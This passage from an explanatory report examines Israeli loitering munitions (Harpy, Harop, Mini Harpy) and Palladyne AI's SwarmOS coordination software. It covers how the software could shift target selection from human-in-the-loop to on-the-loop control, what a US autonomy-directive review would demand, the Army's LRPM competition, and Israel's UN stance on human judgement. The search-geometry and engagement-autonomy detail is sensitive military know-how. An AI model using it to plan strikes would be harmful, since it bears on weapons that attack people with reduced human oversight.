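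Sharing bearings could make searches much faster. Suppose a radar transmits for five seconds and one Harpy measures its direction to within two degrees either way, but can only place it between 5 and 20 kilometres away. The radar could be anywhere in a wedge of about 13 square kilometres. If a second Harpy detects the same transmission from another direction, software can find where the two bearings cross. If both weapons are 10 kilometres from the radar and their bearings cross at right angles, the radar must lie in a patch about 700 metres on each side, or 0.5 square kilometres.

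A Harop could then fly to the patch. With the picture size and checking time assumed earlier, its operator would need four pictures and 20 seconds to search the patch, compared with 66 pictures and five and a half minutes for the wedge. If the radar had stopped transmitting, the camera could still find it.

So far, the software has changed the search and part of detection, but the operator still selects the target and orders the attack. The next steps could follow in several ways:

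- The operator selects four launchers, and the software works out which Harop should hit which. People have still chosen the targets.
- The software proposes four launchers, and the operator approves each attack. The weapon remains human-in-the-loop, with the risk of nominal control.
- The software selects the launchers and sends the Harops unless the operator objects. The operator is now on the loop, and the engagements are autonomous.

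The phrase "autonomous collaborative strike", from Palladyne AI's comparison page, could describe any of the three arrangements, and the company has not published which one it plans for Harop. Its announcement promises "human-on-the-loop decision-making", which would match the third arrangement if the company uses the term strictly. But that passage describes the company's software for many kinds of machine, so it is weak evidence about Harop.

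Another partnership indicates that SwarmOS can do more than exchange messages. *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics to Integrate SwarmOS Collaborative Autonomy Software* (2026), an August announcement, describes SwarmOS as providing on-board perception and coordination against several targets. Combined with NORDA's module, the software is supposed to let aircraft detect, track and engage targets on land and at sea. A version with the same perception functions could give Harop the camera recognition that IAI does not advertise. The announcement does not establish that Palladyne AI will install that version on IAI's weapons.

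Coordination also changes the operator's workload. If one person supervises six Harops and each sends a target for approval once a minute, the operator has ten seconds to assess each one and no time left to watch a dive. Adding weapons without adding operators would therefore weaken control, even if every attack still required approval.

SwarmOS might give people less control over Harop but more over Harpy. The basic Harpy has no link to its crew, so it cannot share data unless it also has a radio. Wolff's statement about existing hardware suggests either that the licensed Harpy already has a radio or that he was thinking only of the computer. If there is a radio, Palladyne AI could also use it to let an operator assign targets or call off an attack.

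### What an American review would require

The US directive on autonomy in weapons does not ban weapons such as Harpy, but it requires an additional senior review for most autonomous weapons. Before formal development, the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman have to approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

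The reviewers examine whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area they intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for further instructions. Engineers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and operators need controls they can understand. Lawyers must also review the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

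Harpy would very probably need this review. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, but Harpy attacks distant radars without supervision. Palladyne AI could try to argue that Harpy is only a fire-and-forget missile for a target that the crew has already selected. Wolff's own sales pitch makes that difficult, because he told Breaking Defense that Harpy can spend up to nine hours "waiting for the bad guys to poke their heads up", and the crew has not selected a radar that is still unknown to it.

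The reviewers would also want to know what Harpy does when it reaches the edge of its search area or runs out of time. Without a radio it can't ask for instructions, so it has to break off the search on its own. American planners could make approval easier by limiting the search to a small area and a short time, though this would give up some of the endurance that Palladyne AI advertises.

A standard Harop whose operator selects every target would not need the senior review, but it would still need ordinary testing and a legal review. The Pentagon would also have to settle what happens when the datalink fails, which IAI leaves open. The directive does not let a semi-autonomous weapon of this kind select new targets after losing contact. SIPRI reports a stricter rule for Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down missiles aimed at armoured vehicles. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy apparently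 shuts down if it loses contact with its operator.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those without an autonomous mode. The version of Mini Harpy that IAI offers with "fully autonomous operation as an option" would therefore need the senior review even if American crews never intended to use that option. A version with the mode removed could probably avoid the review, but reviewers would need to confirm that a software setting could not restore the mode.

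The same reasoning applies to SwarmOS on Harop. The weapon's status would stay the same if the software only exchanged positions, but it would come under review if the software could select and attack targets without approval. The Pentagon would therefore have to control software versions as carefully as it controls purchases of the weapon. President Trump has ordered an update of the directive, so these requirements could change before any of IAI's weapons reaches an American unit.

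### The Army competition

Palladyne AI first pursued the US Army's Long Range Precision Munition (LRPM) program. Defense Daily's *Army Plans October LRPM Prototype Award* reported that the Army wanted a company to integrate a weapon for use against air defences more than 100 kilometres away, and planned to build 200 to 600 prototypes. Breaking Defense valued the award, planned for October 2026, at $100 million to $200 million.

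The range requirement favoured Harpy and Harop over Mini Harpy, whose advertised range is exactly 100 kilometres. But the Army had not asked for a seeker that homes on radars. Wolff said his company would offer Harpy's seeker as an extra, but conceded that he didn't know whether anyone would take up the offer.

Palladyne AI also faced an established competitor, the American company Anduril. An American soldier had operated Anduril's Altius-700M at an exercise in Morocco in early May 2026, according to Roaten (2026) in *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence*. The Army fired five of the munitions there, in simultaneous strikes of two and three. Ames (2026), in *The U.S. Army’s PAE Fires Demonstrates Autonomy and One-to-Many Control with LRPM*, describes the LRPM as an Altius 700 with a government-designed payload and a range of more than 290 kilometres, and expects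 the first deliveries to units by the end of 2027.

Neither the Army nor Palladyne AI appears to have announced an October award to the company by early December 2026. The Army may have delayed the decision or made an award that received little attention. The programme's progress with the Altius suggests that IAI's weapons were at best challengers, but it doesn't show who won the integration work.

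The Army's terms are no clearer than IAI's. Ames calls the LRPM "semi-autonomous (optionally human-on-the-loop)", but semi-autonomous and human-on-the-loop weapons are separate categories in American policy. "Optionally" could mean that the LRPM has a second, human-on-the-loop mode, which would make it an autonomous weapon when that mode is on. It could also mean only that an operator may supervise the flight after selecting the targets. The phrase "as an option" is similarly ambiguous for Mini Harpy.

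### Israel's position at the United Nations

Israel owns IAI, and its position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons is compatible with selling Harpy. Its delegates have long argued that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's life, from research and programming to testing, approval and the decision to use it. On this view, the weapon operates as people designed it to and makes no decisions of its own. Israel has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgement" to the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control", and has opposed a new treaty, arguing that the existing law of war is enough.

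This standard does not require a person to approve each attack. For Harpy, people would exercise judgement when they design the weapon, compile its emitter library, set its search area and decide to launch it. Israel is right that people make these choices and that the law applies to them. A commander who sent Harpys to search a crowded city could break existing law.

Almost any programmed weapon would meet a requirement for human judgement at some point in its life. That requirement alone cannot distinguish Harpy from Harop, even though only Harop's crew will see the target. A government that wants an operator to approve every attack would have to write that into its own orders or purchase contracts, because Israel's general assurance about human judgement doesn't include it.

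The UN expert group's consensus report of September 2026 did not settle this disagreement. Israel could have blocked the report under the consensus rule, but a state can let a text pass without endorsing every reading of it, as Turkey's separate statement showed. Under the group's December 2025 draft characterisation, Harpy would count as an autonomous weapon even though people set its target parameters. A Mini Harpy with the autonomous mode would also count, but a standard Harop would not.

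UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, but the expert group had no power to adopt one. It reported to the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had scheduled a review conference for November 2026 to consider next steps.
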